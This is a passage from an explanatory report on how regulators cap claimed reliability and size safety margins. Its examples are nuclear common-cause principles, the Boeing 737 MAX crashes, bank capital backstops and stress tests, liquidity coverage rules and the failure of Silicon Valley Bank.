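ONR is rewriting its principles. The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (ONR, 2026) sets no numerical limit in its principle on common-cause failure, but it does state that common causes, rather than the number of redundant sets of equipment, limit a system's reliability. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) says it wants shorter principles that express their purpose without prescribing detailed methods, and that it plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026. A general principle is easier to fit to a new design, but it gives an inspector less basis for challenging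 an operator who claims an implausibly low probability of failure.

In the draft, ONR still wants operators of the most hazardous sites to consider that their analysis may be incorrect or incomplete, and not to dismiss a possible severe accident only because its frequency is low.

### The single-failure rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers face the strictest kind of cap. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises the rule that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure condition in a civil aircraft. The designer has to assume that each part fails, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives. The US Federal Aviation Administration had long set out this principle in guidance, and in 2024 it wrote it into the regulation. Catastrophic failures must also be extremely improbable.

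Flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added the software, called MCAS, to push the nose down when the sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle.

The rule did not prevent this because it applies only to failures the designer has classified as catastrophic. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels lower, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power over the tail and let it act at low speeds, but kept an assessment under which one sensor was enough.

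In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor on each of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly activated MCAS shortly after take-off. The same readings set off other warnings, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing then changed the software to compare the aircraft's two sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack became too high.

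In effect, Boeing had counted the pilots as a layer and set no limit on how much protection it assumed they would provide. Chemical engineers usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten. If Boeing had assumed the same of pilots, it would have had to expect at least one false activation in ten to end in disaster, and it could hardly have kept the "major" rating.

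Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical but egregious example of how modern aircraft fail. They trace such accidents to mistakes about what the system should do and which hazards it must cope with, rather than to equipment failing to meet its specification. How well a rule about single failures works depends on how well people have analysed what each failure would do.

### Arbitrary numbers and weaker incentives

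Nobody can derive the factor-of-ten limit for a control system from first principles, so it is fair to ask why it is not five or twenty. ONR openly calls its own limit a judgement. But the uncapped figure is often a judgement too, even if it is stated more precisely. The limits also roughly follow the evidence a company can realistically collect, since it can run tens of thousands of tests on a safety computer but not tens of millions.

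A second objection is that caps discourage companies from improving a layer. A company that improves its control system from one failure in ten to one in 1,000 gets no extra credit, although accidents would become rarer, so it may spend the money elsewhere. A cap does less harm if the company can earn a higher one. Under IEC 61511, a company may claim more than a factor of ten if it designs and manages the control function as a safety system under the standard, and ONR's classes for computers work similarly. Money that goes into a second, different layer instead is often well spent, because a cause shared with other layers might have made the first one fail despite the improvement.

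Caps can also encourage companies to collect weak layers. Four layers capped at 0.1 count as much as two at 0.01, and each of the four needs less evidence. The limits on how often a control system may appear, and on the total credit for several weak systems, are meant to prevent this. A cap also limits only what someone may claim, so a credit of 0.1 is still too generous for an untested layer that actually fails half the time.

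Using capped figures for every purpose could also hide which design is better. ONR allows two sets of figures for computers. Operators typically use best estimates, at 50% confidence, to model the whole plant and find its weak points. To claim that a system is reliable enough, they need figures at 95% to 99% confidence. Showing a failure probability of one in 10,000 takes about 7,000 tests without a failure at 50% confidence, and about 46,000 at 99%.

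### Backstops to banks' risk models

Bank regulators have the same difficulty with risk models. They require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and many countries let large banks estimate that risk with their own models. A bank gains from a low estimate because it then needs less capital. The international Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore added two backstops after the 2008 financial crisis.

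The first is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's Tier 1 capital with its total exposure. Total exposure includes all the bank's assets, without adjusting for risk, and some off-balance-sheet commitments. The international minimum is 3%. The second is the output floor. A bank may use its own models, but the resulting risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure that the regulator's standard factors would give.

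Consider again the example bank, which has 200 in cash and government bonds, 600 in mortgages and 200 in business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 500 under the standard factors. If its own model gives mortgages a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5, its risk-weighted assets fall to 260. If the bank needs capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, the rules give these results.

| Rule | Calculation | Capital required |
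|---|---|---|
| The bank's own model | 8% of 260 | 20.8 |
| The bank's own model with the output floor | 8% of 362.5 | 29 |
| Leverage ratio | 3% of 1,000 | 30 |
| Standard factors | 8% of 500 | 40 |

If the model is wrong and the mortgages lose 4% of their value, the bank loses 24. With only the capital its model requires, it would be insolvent, but either backstop would keep it solvent. The leverage ratio protects more broadly because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of risk, including the regulator's. Standard factors can also be wrong. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates caused losses on its bonds. Regulators had assigned those bonds low or zero factors, which reflected the risk of default but not the risk of rising interest rates.

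### When the leverage ratio rewards risk

When the leverage ratio is the stricter requirement, a bank can take more risk without needing more capital, because the ratio requires as much capital against a government bond as against a risky loan. If the example bank replaced its 200 in cash and bonds with business loans, its risk-weighted assets would rise from 500 to 700.

| Requirement | Capital before the change | Capital after the change |
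|---|---|---|
| 8% of risk-weighted assets | 40 | 56 |
| Leverage ratio of 6% | 60 | 60 |
| Leverage ratio of 4% | 40 | 40 |

With a leverage ratio of 6%, the bank needs 60 in capital whether or not it takes the extra risk. With a ratio of 4%, taking that risk raises the requirement from 40 to 56.

The American agencies gave this as a reason for easing their version for the largest banks, the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, in a final rule of November 2025. The old requirement was 5% for the parent companies and 6% for their insured banks. The new one is 3% plus half of the surcharge that the group already faces for its importance to the financial system, with the addition capped at 1% for insured banks. The agencies argued that the ratio had become a regular constraint instead of a backstop, and that it discouraged banks from holding US government bonds and from trading them when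 markets were under stress.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, voted against the proposal in June 2025. He objected that it would lower the capital required of the insured banks by about $210 billion and make them more likely to fail. He also doubted that they would use the freedom mainly to trade government bonds rather than to pay shareholders or pursue more profitable business.

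The agencies are right about the incentive, but regulators could also correct it without lowering the leverage ratio. In the example, they could keep the ratio at 6% and raise the risk-based requirement to 12%. The bank would then need 60 before the change and 84 after it. The incentive depends on which requirement is stricter, so regulators can correct it by adjusting either one. Raising the risk-based requirement would make lending more expensive, but it would not reduce the protection against errors in the risk factors.

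There is some evidence that the backstop does more good than harm despite the side effect. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, studied a large sample of European banks. Banks constrained by a leverage ratio took somewhat more risk, but the extra capital more than offset that risk, and highly leveraged banks became less likely to get into distress. They studied the modest ratio in the Basel rules, so the result is weaker evidence about a requirement of 5% or 6%.

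### The American proposal to end parallel calculations

The United States has used a different check on internal models. The largest and most internationally active banks calculate their risk-based ratios twice, once with the standard factors and once with their own models, and the stricter result applies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. This is tougher than the international output floor because the standard calculation counts in full instead of at 72.5%. If a bank's own models produce a higher risk estimate than the standard factors do, the bank also has to hold capital for the additional risk.

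In March 2026 the agencies proposed to replace these banks' two calculations with one that uses more detailed standard factors. The proposal was part of a package that would also lower capital requirements. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, banks could use internal models only for market risk (the risk of losses on what they trade), and only with a supervisor's approval for each trading desk.

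The agencies want to spare banks the duplicate work, and they consider the results of internal models uncertain and volatile. They also hope that lower requirements for mortgages and business loans will keep such lending within regulated banks. The first reason is strong, because banks that no longer use their own models for loans can't use them to understate risk, which removes much of the need for a second calculation.

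But there would then be fewer checks on the standard factors. If a bank's own data showed that a class of loans was riskier than its factor implied, the risk-based rules would no longer require the bank to hold extra capital against those loans. Every large bank would also use the same factors, so if regulators set one too low, all of them would be short of capital at once. Apart from the Federal Reserve's stress tests, the main remaining protection would be the leverage ratio, which the agencies had lowered four months earlier.

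## Sizing a capital buffer

Backstops keep a bank from claiming that it needs hardly any capital, but they don't determine how much is enough. The example bank has capital of 60, so it can lose up to 60 on mortgages, on business loans or to a dishonest employee and still cover its debts. A relief valve protects only against high pressure, while capital absorbs losses from any cause, including one that defeats all of the bank's other checks. Nobody has to predict the cause, but someone has to estimate how large the total loss could be, which depends mostly on how many borrowers default together.

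### The Basel requirements

The Basel Committee expresses its requirements as percentages of risk-weighted assets. A bank must always hold at least 4.5% in CET1, 6% in Tier 1 capital and 8% in total capital. Total capital is Tier 1 plus Tier 2, which is mostly long-term debt that ranks behind depositors and other ordinary creditors if the bank fails.

Banks must also hold buffers of CET1 above the minimums. The capital conservation buffer is 2.5% for every bank. The countercyclical buffer is normally between 0 and 2.5%, and each country's authorities raise it when lending grows dangerously fast and cut it when losses occur. Banks whose failure would damage the global financial system must also meet a surcharge of 1% to 3.5%.

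The example bank has CET1 of 60 and risk-weighted assets of 500, so its CET1 ratio is 12%. It has no other kind of capital, so its CET1 must cover the whole 8% minimum. Suppose it is too small for the surcharge and its country has set the countercyclical buffer at 1%.

| Requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum total capital | 8% | 40 |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | 12.5 |
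| Countercyclical buffer | 1% | 5 |
| Total required | 11.5% | 57.5 |
| Capital the bank has | 12% | 60 |

A bank may draw on its capital buffers without breaking the rules, but it must then retain part of its earnings instead of spending them on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The Basel rules divide the buffers into quarters, and the share of earnings a bank must retain rises as its capital falls into each lower quarter.

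| Example bank's capital | Share of earnings it must retain |
|---|---|
| Above 57.5 | none |
| 53.1 to 57.5 | 40% |
| 48.8 to 53.1 | 60% |
| 44.4 to 48.8 | 80% |
| 40 to 44.4 | 100% |

If the bank loses 10, its capital falls to 50. It must then retain 60% of its earnings, so if it earns 10, it can pay out 4. If the authorities cut the countercyclical buffer to zero, capital of 50 falls in the top quarter of the smaller buffer, and the bank can pay out 6.

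If the bank's capital falls below 40, it breaches the minimum, and its supervisors can demand new capital, arrange a sale or close it. With capital of 35 it would still be solvent, but it might not stay open. So only about 20 of its 60 can absorb losses while it operates normally. The other 40 mainly protects depositors and other creditors if the bank has to close.

### The one-factor model

The 8% minimum dates from the first Basel agreement, in 1988, and nobody derived it from a model. But regulators do use a model, the internal-ratings formula, to set the risk factors for banks that estimate their own borrowers' chances of default. The formula builds on work by the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek.

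Each borrower's financial health $X_i$ depends on the state of the economy $Z$, which is the same for all borrowers, and on the borrower's own luck $e_i$:

$$X_i = \sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\;e_i$$

Both $Z$ and $e_i$ follow the standard normal distribution, and $r$ is the correlation between any two borrowers' financial health. A borrower defaults if $X_i$ falls below a threshold, which the analyst chooses so that this happens with the borrower's average default probability $p$. Once $Z$ is known, borrowers default independently of one another, each with probability

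$$p(Z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{r}\,Z}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In a large pool of small loans, individual luck averages out and the share of borrowers who default is close to $p(Z)$. This is the structure of Eckhardt and Lee's software model, with the state of the economy in place of the difficulty of a demand.

Regulators chose a state of the economy so bad that only one year in 1,000 is worse, which means $Z = -3.09$. If $p$ is 1% and $r$ is 0.12, the fraction in the formula is (−2.33 + 0.346 × 3.09)/0.938, or about −1.34, and the default rate is 9%. Interest covers the usual 1%, so the bank needs capital only for the defaults beyond that. The last column of the table gives this capital for the example bank's business loans of 200, assuming the bank loses 40% of a loan when the borrower defaults. The column leaves out a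 further adjustment for how long the loans run.

| Correlation $r$ | Default rate in the one-in-1,000 year | Capital for loans of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.12 | 9.0% | 6.4 |
| 0.24 | 17.6% | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 32.9 |

The average default rate is 1% in every row, so the differences come entirely from correlation. Doubling $r$ from 0.12 to 0.24 raises the default rate in the bad year more than doubling the default probability does. With $p$ at 2% and $r$ still at 0.12, it would be 14.7%.

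It would be hard to detect these correlations in a bank's own records. The $r$ in the formula is the correlation between borrowers' financial health. Their actual defaults are much more weakly correlated, at about 0.012 when $r$ is 0.12 and about 0.03 when it is 0.24, and a bank would need data from many recessions to tell those two values apart. Regulators therefore let banks estimate $p$ but set $r$ themselves. For companies, $r$ is between 0.12 and 0.24 and is lower for riskier borrowers, on the theory that their troubles more often have causes specific to them. For ordinary mortgages it is 0.15. A company with a 1% default probability is assigned an $r$ of about 0.19, which gives a default rate of 14% in the bad year. In effect, regulators have limited how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by spreading its loans among many borrowers.

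### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can check the one-in-1,000 claim, because banks have useful records for only a few decades. By the rule for failure-free trials, confirming it would take about 3,000 independent years without a worse loss. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution for convenience, which may make extreme years look rarer than they are. Bankers relied on the same distribution to price mortgage securities before 2008.

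The formula also applies only to pools of many small loans. Suppose the example bank had just four business loans of 50, each with a 1% chance of default. One default would cost the bank 20, more than the 13.3 that the formula requires even at a correlation of 0.24. At least one of the four would default in about one year in 25.

The formula leaves out two other effects that make bad years worse. A bank recovers less from each defaulted mortgage when many borrowers default at once, because it has to sell the houses into a falling market. Regulators allow for this by asking for loss estimates that suit a downturn. The formula has no similar correction for the amplification that Covi and Škrinjarić modelled. Like the standard factors, it ignores losses from rising interest rates.

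### Stress tests

Supervisors' other method is to choose one severe recession and calculate how it would affect every loan and security and the bank's earnings over the same months. They don't have to estimate a correlation, because they assume the losses happen together.

In the United States, large banks have a stress capital buffer, based on the stress test result, instead of the conservation buffer. It equals the fall in a bank's CET1 ratio from the start of the scenario to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends, and is at least 2.5%. Suppose the example bank loses 12 on its mortgages (2%) and 12 on its business loans (6%) in the scenario, and earns 10 before these losses. Its capital falls by 14, or 2.8% of risk-weighted assets. If it plans dividends of 2, another 0.4%, its stress capital buffer is 3.2%. Together with the 8% minimum, this means it needs capital of 11.2% of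 risk-weighted assets, or 56.

The Federal Reserve published its latest stress test results, for 32 banks, on 24 June 2026. In the scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall 30% and commercial property prices fall 39%. The banks would lose $708 billion on loans, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards and $160 billion on business lending (Federal Reserve, 2026). Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% (Associated Press, *All 32 of the nation’s biggest banks*, 2026). Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that this was the smallest decline since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020.

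The fall of only 1.6 points depends heavily on projected earnings. Loan losses were higher than in the previous year's test, but higher interest income more than made up for them. If a real recession also reduced that income, capital would fall further. Interest rates also decline in the scenario, which raises the value of the banks' bonds. Passing the test therefore shows that a bank could survive a deep recession with falling rates, but gives little evidence that it could survive a sharp rise in rates like the one before 2023. Supervisors can add scenarios to cover such gaps, but only for dangers that someone has foreseen.

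### Published models and averaged results

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve changed how it runs the tests. It will ask for public comment each year on the scenarios and on important changes to its models, and will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules closely follow proposals from 2025, under which the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, final scenarios by 15 February and full documentation of the models by 15 May (Sullivan & Cromwell 2025). Current capital requirements will stay in place until 2027 so that the Federal Reserve can calculate new ones with models on which the public has commented.

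Averaging starts in 2028. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article by 鲍 on the vote, reports that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Averaging alone would halve the typical change if results vary independently from year to year, because each new result replaces the one from two years before and each counts for half.

Averaging makes the buffer more stable but slower to respond to changes in a bank's risk. If the example bank moves into riskier loans and its projected fall in capital rises from 2.8% to 4.8%, its buffer rises by only one percentage point in the first year, though the bank already carries all of the extra risk. When a bank becomes safer, its buffer takes just as long to come down.

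Publishing the models may do more harm than averaging does. Suppose the model projects losses of 2% on one class of business loans and 8% on another, while both would really lose 5%. A bank that moves 100 from the second class to the first cuts its projected loss by 6 but leaves its real loss unchanged. Banks that can't see the model will make different guesses about which loans have low projected losses, but if it is published, they can all find the same mistake and shift their lending the same way, making the mistake a common cause of failure. They would also have to sell the same assets in a crisis. In 2019 the Federal Reserve gave this danger as a reason for disclosing its models only in part.

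There are also good arguments for publishing the models. Outsiders who can read them may find such mistakes before a crisis does. Banks could already infer a good deal from their results each year, so secrecy gave limited protection. Banks with large trading books will now face two different market shocks a year, and the worse result will count, so it will be harder to prepare for only one. Bank trade groups also argue that openness makes the tests more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more carefully. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the groups had sued for this openness and dropped the case on 3 December 2026.

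Michael Barr, the one governor to vote against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the advocacy group Better Markets, would stop using the tests to set requirements and instead use them flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would remove the reward for gaming the model, but it would leave large banks without a buffer that responds to their own risks. Nobody yet knows whether banks' portfolios will converge, but supervisors have the data to measure how much they overlap before and after the models become public.

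### Whether banks use their buffers

A buffer helps borrowers in a recession only if banks are willing to run it down. The first large test came in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic led regulators in many countries to urge banks to use their buffers and keep lending, and the Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero.

Most banks did not use their buffers. *Caution: do not cross!* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022), a European Central Bank working paper, examined euro area loan records and found that banks with little capital above their buffer requirements lent less than other banks, even after accounting for government support. Companies that depended on these banks could not fully replace the loans, and they cut jobs. *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic* (Berrospide, Gupta and Seay, 2021) found the same pattern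 in the United States. Banks that entered the pandemic close to their buffers cut loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4% more per quarter than other banks did, and were 4% more likely to end a lending relationship.

A bank is reluctant to use its capital buffer because the resulting restrictions on dividends would upset its shareholders, other lenders might take a falling capital ratio as a sign of trouble, and it can't be sure how soon its supervisor will want the buffer rebuilt. It therefore treats the top of the buffer much like the minimum requirement and keeps its own margin above that.

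The pandemic showed that banks were reluctant to use their buffers to keep lending, but it provided little evidence of how well buffers absorb heavy losses. Governments guaranteed loans and replaced lost incomes, so banks never suffered the losses that a recession of that depth would normally cause. The evidence supports buffers that the authorities can cut in a crisis, because banks can then use that capital without breaching a requirement. The Federal Reserve could not cut its countercyclical buffer in 2020 because it had never set it above zero.

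### Capital and the cost of crises

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) uses the longest record, the balance sheets of banking systems in 17 advanced economies back to 1870. It measures capital against total assets, without adjusting for risk. Countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a financial crisis, either over the whole period or after the Second World War. Rapid growth in lending predicted crises much better. But once a crisis came, economies with better-capitalised banks recovered much faster.

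The finding fits the difference between barriers and buffers. Capital does not stop banks across a country from lending too much against overpriced houses, but it leaves more of them able to lend afterwards.

The evidence that higher capital does not prevent crises is weaker than the evidence that it speeds recovery. Investors and regulators may demand more capital when they see danger coming, which would hide any preventive effect in the data. Crises are also rare, even over 150 years. The recovery result is uncertain too, because countries with strong banks may recover faster for other reasons. But if higher capital does speed recovery, lowering capital requirements will make the next crisis worse, and a few calm years after a cut would be no evidence that it was safe.

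### The American package of March 2026

Reports usually say that the package that would end large banks' parallel calculations would cut their CET1 requirement by 4.8%, meaning 4.8% of the requirement, not 4.8 percentage points. This would lower the example bank's requirement of 57.5 by 2.8. The March proposals account for only half of the cut, according to a staff memo by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*.

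| Change | Effect on the largest banks' CET1 requirement |
|---|---|
| New risk-based rules | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for the most important banks | −3.8% |
| Stress tests: trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The Federal Reserve has since said that the September stress-test rules would not materially change overall requirements. That is hard to reconcile with the 2.4% reduction that the memo attributes to the tests, unless the two statements cover different changes to the models.

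The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to seek comment on the proposals. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, argued that excessive requirements on low-risk activities had restricted credit without making banks much safer, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The staff said that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the 2008 crisis.

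Barr dissented, counting more than 20 substantial departures from the Basel standard, all of them downward (*Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, 2026). He estimated that the proposals and the earlier cut to the leverage ratio would together reduce Tier 1 requirements for the most important banks by 6%, or $60 billion. These eight banks hold about 60% of the sector's assets, according to a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Barr's own earlier plans would have raised requirements for the biggest banks, first by 19% and, in a later version, by 9%, according to Banking Dive.

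The two sides disagree most clearly about the surcharge, which depends on a score for size, complexity and similar features. The Federal Reserve fixed the score's weights years ago, so a bank that merely grows with the economy faces a higher surcharge over time. In a Federal Reserve statement (2026), Governor Christopher Waller called this a distortion and supported linking the score to the size of the economy. That is reasonable for future growth, but Barr's objection to another part of the change is harder to answer. The Federal Reserve had meant short-term borrowing from financial markets, which lenders can withdraw quickly, to make up 20% of the scores. Its share reached about 30% because the banks relied on it more than expected. The proposal would scale that share back to 20%, and Barr argued that finding a risk to be larger than expected is a poor reason to give it less weight.

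The staff and Barr also disagree about trading. The staff expected the higher risk-based requirements for trading and operational losses to roughly offset the lower requirements from the stress tests. Barr calculated that the combined changes for market risk would lower the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%. He also pointed out that the standard calculation for market risk, which is a floor under banks' own models in the Basel rules, would become a ceiling. It would then no longer correct a model that is too optimistic. If the standard calculation gives 8, a bank would need only 5 if its own model gives 5, and 8 if its model gives 12.

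Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The surcharge rule should come at the same time, and banks no longer expect large changes to the text, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report. One of their remaining complaints concerns credit lines that they can cancel at any time, such as those on credit cards. Banks now need no capital against the unused part of these lines, and the proposal would require capital against 10% of it. Banks say this would force them to offer less credit. The regulators reply that banks may not cancel the lines under stress. Engineers have the same doubt about whether an operator will respond to an alarm as planned, so they limit how much risk reduction they attribute to that response.

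### Britain and the euro area

In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also lowered its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 requirements, from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. For the example bank, that would be a cut of 5 in required capital, which is larger than the American cut in proportion to the requirement.

In the same month, the European Central Bank proposed simplifying the euro area's capital buffers by merging them into two, one that stays in place and one that the authorities can release in a crisis. The ECB did not present this as a way to lower capital overall. The change would need new European Union legislation. It would give banks fewer rules to follow, but it would have helped in 2020 only if the releasable buffer had been large enough before the crisis began.

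## Holding liquidity that does not depend on one source

More capital would not have helped the example bank in the week when depositors and other lenders asked for 250 and it had only 200 in cash and government bonds. Such a week is more likely than you would expect from individual depositors' habits, because depositors don't decide independently in a bank run. Suppose the bank owes its 940 to 10,000 depositors with equal balances, and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing everything in a given month. If they decided independently, total withdrawals would almost never exceed 6% of deposits.

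Diamond and Dybvig, in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), explained why depositors may all withdraw their money from a solvent bank. Suppose the example bank's loans of 800 would fetch only 85% of their value if sold in a hurry. With its cash and bonds, the bank could raise 880, but it owes 940. Everyone gets their money back if everyone waits, but a depositor who expects the others to withdraw should try to withdraw first, because the last in the queue will lose money. Deposit insurance removes the reason to hurry, but in the United States it generally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and many companies keep far more than that in their accounts.

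### The 30-day test

The main international rule against this danger is the liquidity coverage ratio. Under the Basel Committee's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio* (2019), a bank must have enough high-quality liquid assets, meaning cash and securities that it can quickly turn into cash with little loss, to survive 30 days of severe stress. The scenario combines trouble at the bank itself with a crisis in the markets. Some depositors leave, some lenders refuse to renew their loans, customers draw on credit lines, and a lower credit rating obliges the bank to hand over more collateral. The ratio is

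$$\text{LCR} = \frac{\text{high-quality liquid assets}}{\text{net cash outflows over 30 days}} \ge 100\%$$

To calculate the outflows, the bank sorts its funding by type and multiplies each amount by a run-off rate, the share that regulators assume will leave within 30 days. The example bank's 940 might consist of the following.

| Funding | Amount | Run-off rate | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, insured household deposits | 500 | 5% | 25 |
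| Other household deposits | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Uninsured deposits of ordinary companies | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| Loans from financial firms, due this month | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| Total | 940 | | 195 |

The bank may subtract money it expects to receive. If its borrowers owe it 30 this month, it can count about half, because regulators assume it will go on lending to its customers. Its net outflows are then 195 − 15 = 180. It cannot count credit lines promised by other banks, since those banks may be short of cash in the same crisis.

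The liquid assets fall into three classes. A haircut is a deduction from an asset's market value that allows for a lower price under stress.

| Class | Examples | Haircut |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Cash, central-bank reserves, the safest government bonds | usually none |
| Level 2A | Highly rated company bonds, some public-sector bonds | 15% |
| Level 2B | Lower-rated company bonds, some shares and mortgage securities | 25% or 50% |

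The example bank's 200 is all Level 1, so its ratio is 200/180, or 111%. It passes the test, but withdrawals of 250 in one week would exhaust its cash. The run-off rates are the regulators' assumptions about how bad a run can be, and meeting the requirement does not guarantee that a bank would survive a worse one.

The Basel Committee expects banks to use their liquid assets under stress, even if their liquidity coverage ratio then falls below 100%. But banks were reluctant to use their capital buffers in 2020, so it is doubtful that they would use their liquid assets either.

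### Caps on inflows and on less liquid assets

The rule also limits how far a bank may rely on any one protection, much as engineers limit how much protection they count from a control system. Expected inflows may cover at most 75% of outflows, so every bank needs liquid assets worth at least a quarter of its outflows. Level 2 assets may make up at most 40% of the stock of liquid assets after haircuts, and Level 2B assets at most 15%.

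Suppose a bank has outflows of 100, expected inflows of 95, Level 1 assets of 12, and Level 2A assets of 20 after the haircut. Under the first cap, it may subtract only 75 of its inflows from its outflows. Under the second, Level 1 assets must make up at least 60% of the stock, so the stock can be at most 12/0.6 = 20, and 12 of the Level 2A assets don't count.

| Caps applied | Liquid assets | Net outflows | Ratio |
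|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 5 | 640% |
| Inflows only | 32 | 25 | 128% |
| Level 2 only | 20 | 5 | 400% |
| Both | 20 | 25 | 80% |

Without the caps, this bank's ratio would be 640%, more than six times what it needs. But if 30% of the expected inflows failed to arrive, its net outflows would be 33.5, more than all its liquid assets. The people who owe it money may well fail to pay in the same crisis that drives its depositors away, and the ratio does not show how much the bank depends on them.

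The bank could reach 100% by adding 3 of Level 1 assets, which would raise the permitted stock to 15/0.6 = 25, but not by buying more Level 2A assets.

A second Basel rule, the net stable funding ratio, covers a full year. A bank must have enough stable funding, meaning funding that is unlikely to leave, such as capital, long-term debt and most household deposits, to finance the assets it can't sell quickly. On the assumptions above, and if its loans run for more than a year, the example bank needs about 690 of stable funding and has about 790. The rule limits how much long-term lending a bank can finance with money it must repay next month, but gives little protection against a run that lasts two days.

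### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, had assets of about $209 billion at the end of 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March and were set to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, together about 85% of its deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

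The deposits came from thousands of companies, but they could leave almost as if they belonged to a single depositor. Many of the companies were technology and life-science start-ups with the same venture capital investors. When some investors advised them to withdraw their money, the news spread through the whole group within hours. About 94% of the deposits were above the insurance limit, and the ten largest accounts alone contained $13.3 billion.

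It had also put much of this money into long-term bonds, largely mortgage securities guaranteed by government-backed agencies. By the end of 2022, after interest rates had risen, the bonds the bank intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, while its equity was about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave this loss out of its capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds. The bank was therefore relying on the same bonds for both solvency and cash. It could not pay depositors without selling them, and selling them would use up its capital.

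A March 2026 proposal would close part of this gap. According to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief*, more large banks would have to include most unrealised gains and losses in their CET1, phased in over five years. But the change mainly affects bonds classed as available for sale. At Silicon Valley Bank, bonds like these accounted for only about $2.5 billion of roughly $18 billion in unrealised losses.

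#### Borrowing that the bank had not prepared

A bank that can't sell its bonds without a ruinous loss may still be able to borrow against them. The Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral through its discount window. Silicon Valley Bank had placed little collateral there and had not taken out test loans. Its usual lender was the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, one of eleven government-sponsored institutions that borrow from investors and lend to their member banks. When the run began, Silicon Valley Bank could not move its bonds quickly enough from that lender and from its custodian to the Fed.

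Other banks also had trouble using the window that spring, according to a 2024 central-bank speech published by the BIS, and limited payment-system hours may have made it harder for them to manage their cash. A company that had never started its emergency generator would have a similar problem in a power cut.

Silicon Valley Bank did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio because the Federal Reserve had exempted banks of its type in 2019. The 2023 review estimated that under the earlier, full rule, the bank would have been short of liquid assets by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. The cap on Level 2 assets probably contributed to this shortfall, since many of the bank's mortgage securities would have counted as Level 2.

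The full rule would therefore have revealed the weakness months before the run, but complying with it would probably not have saved the bank. Under the rule, banks must plan for ordinary companies to withdraw at most 40% of their uninsured deposits over 30 days, and this bank's customers tried to withdraw 85% of all deposits in two days. If the bank had corrected its shortfall in 2022, it might not have needed the bond sale that set off the run, but nobody can show that.

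The bank also repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests and responded partly by making the assumptions milder. Supervisors had identified many of the problems but were slow to force changes. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a reorganisation of its supervisors. A recent report on the failure had faulted the separation between the vice chair, who is responsible for supervision, and the regional Reserve Banks that carry it out, according to Legal 500's *Restructuring Of Federal Reserve’s Supervisory Function Announced In Speech* (2026).

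### Credit Suisse

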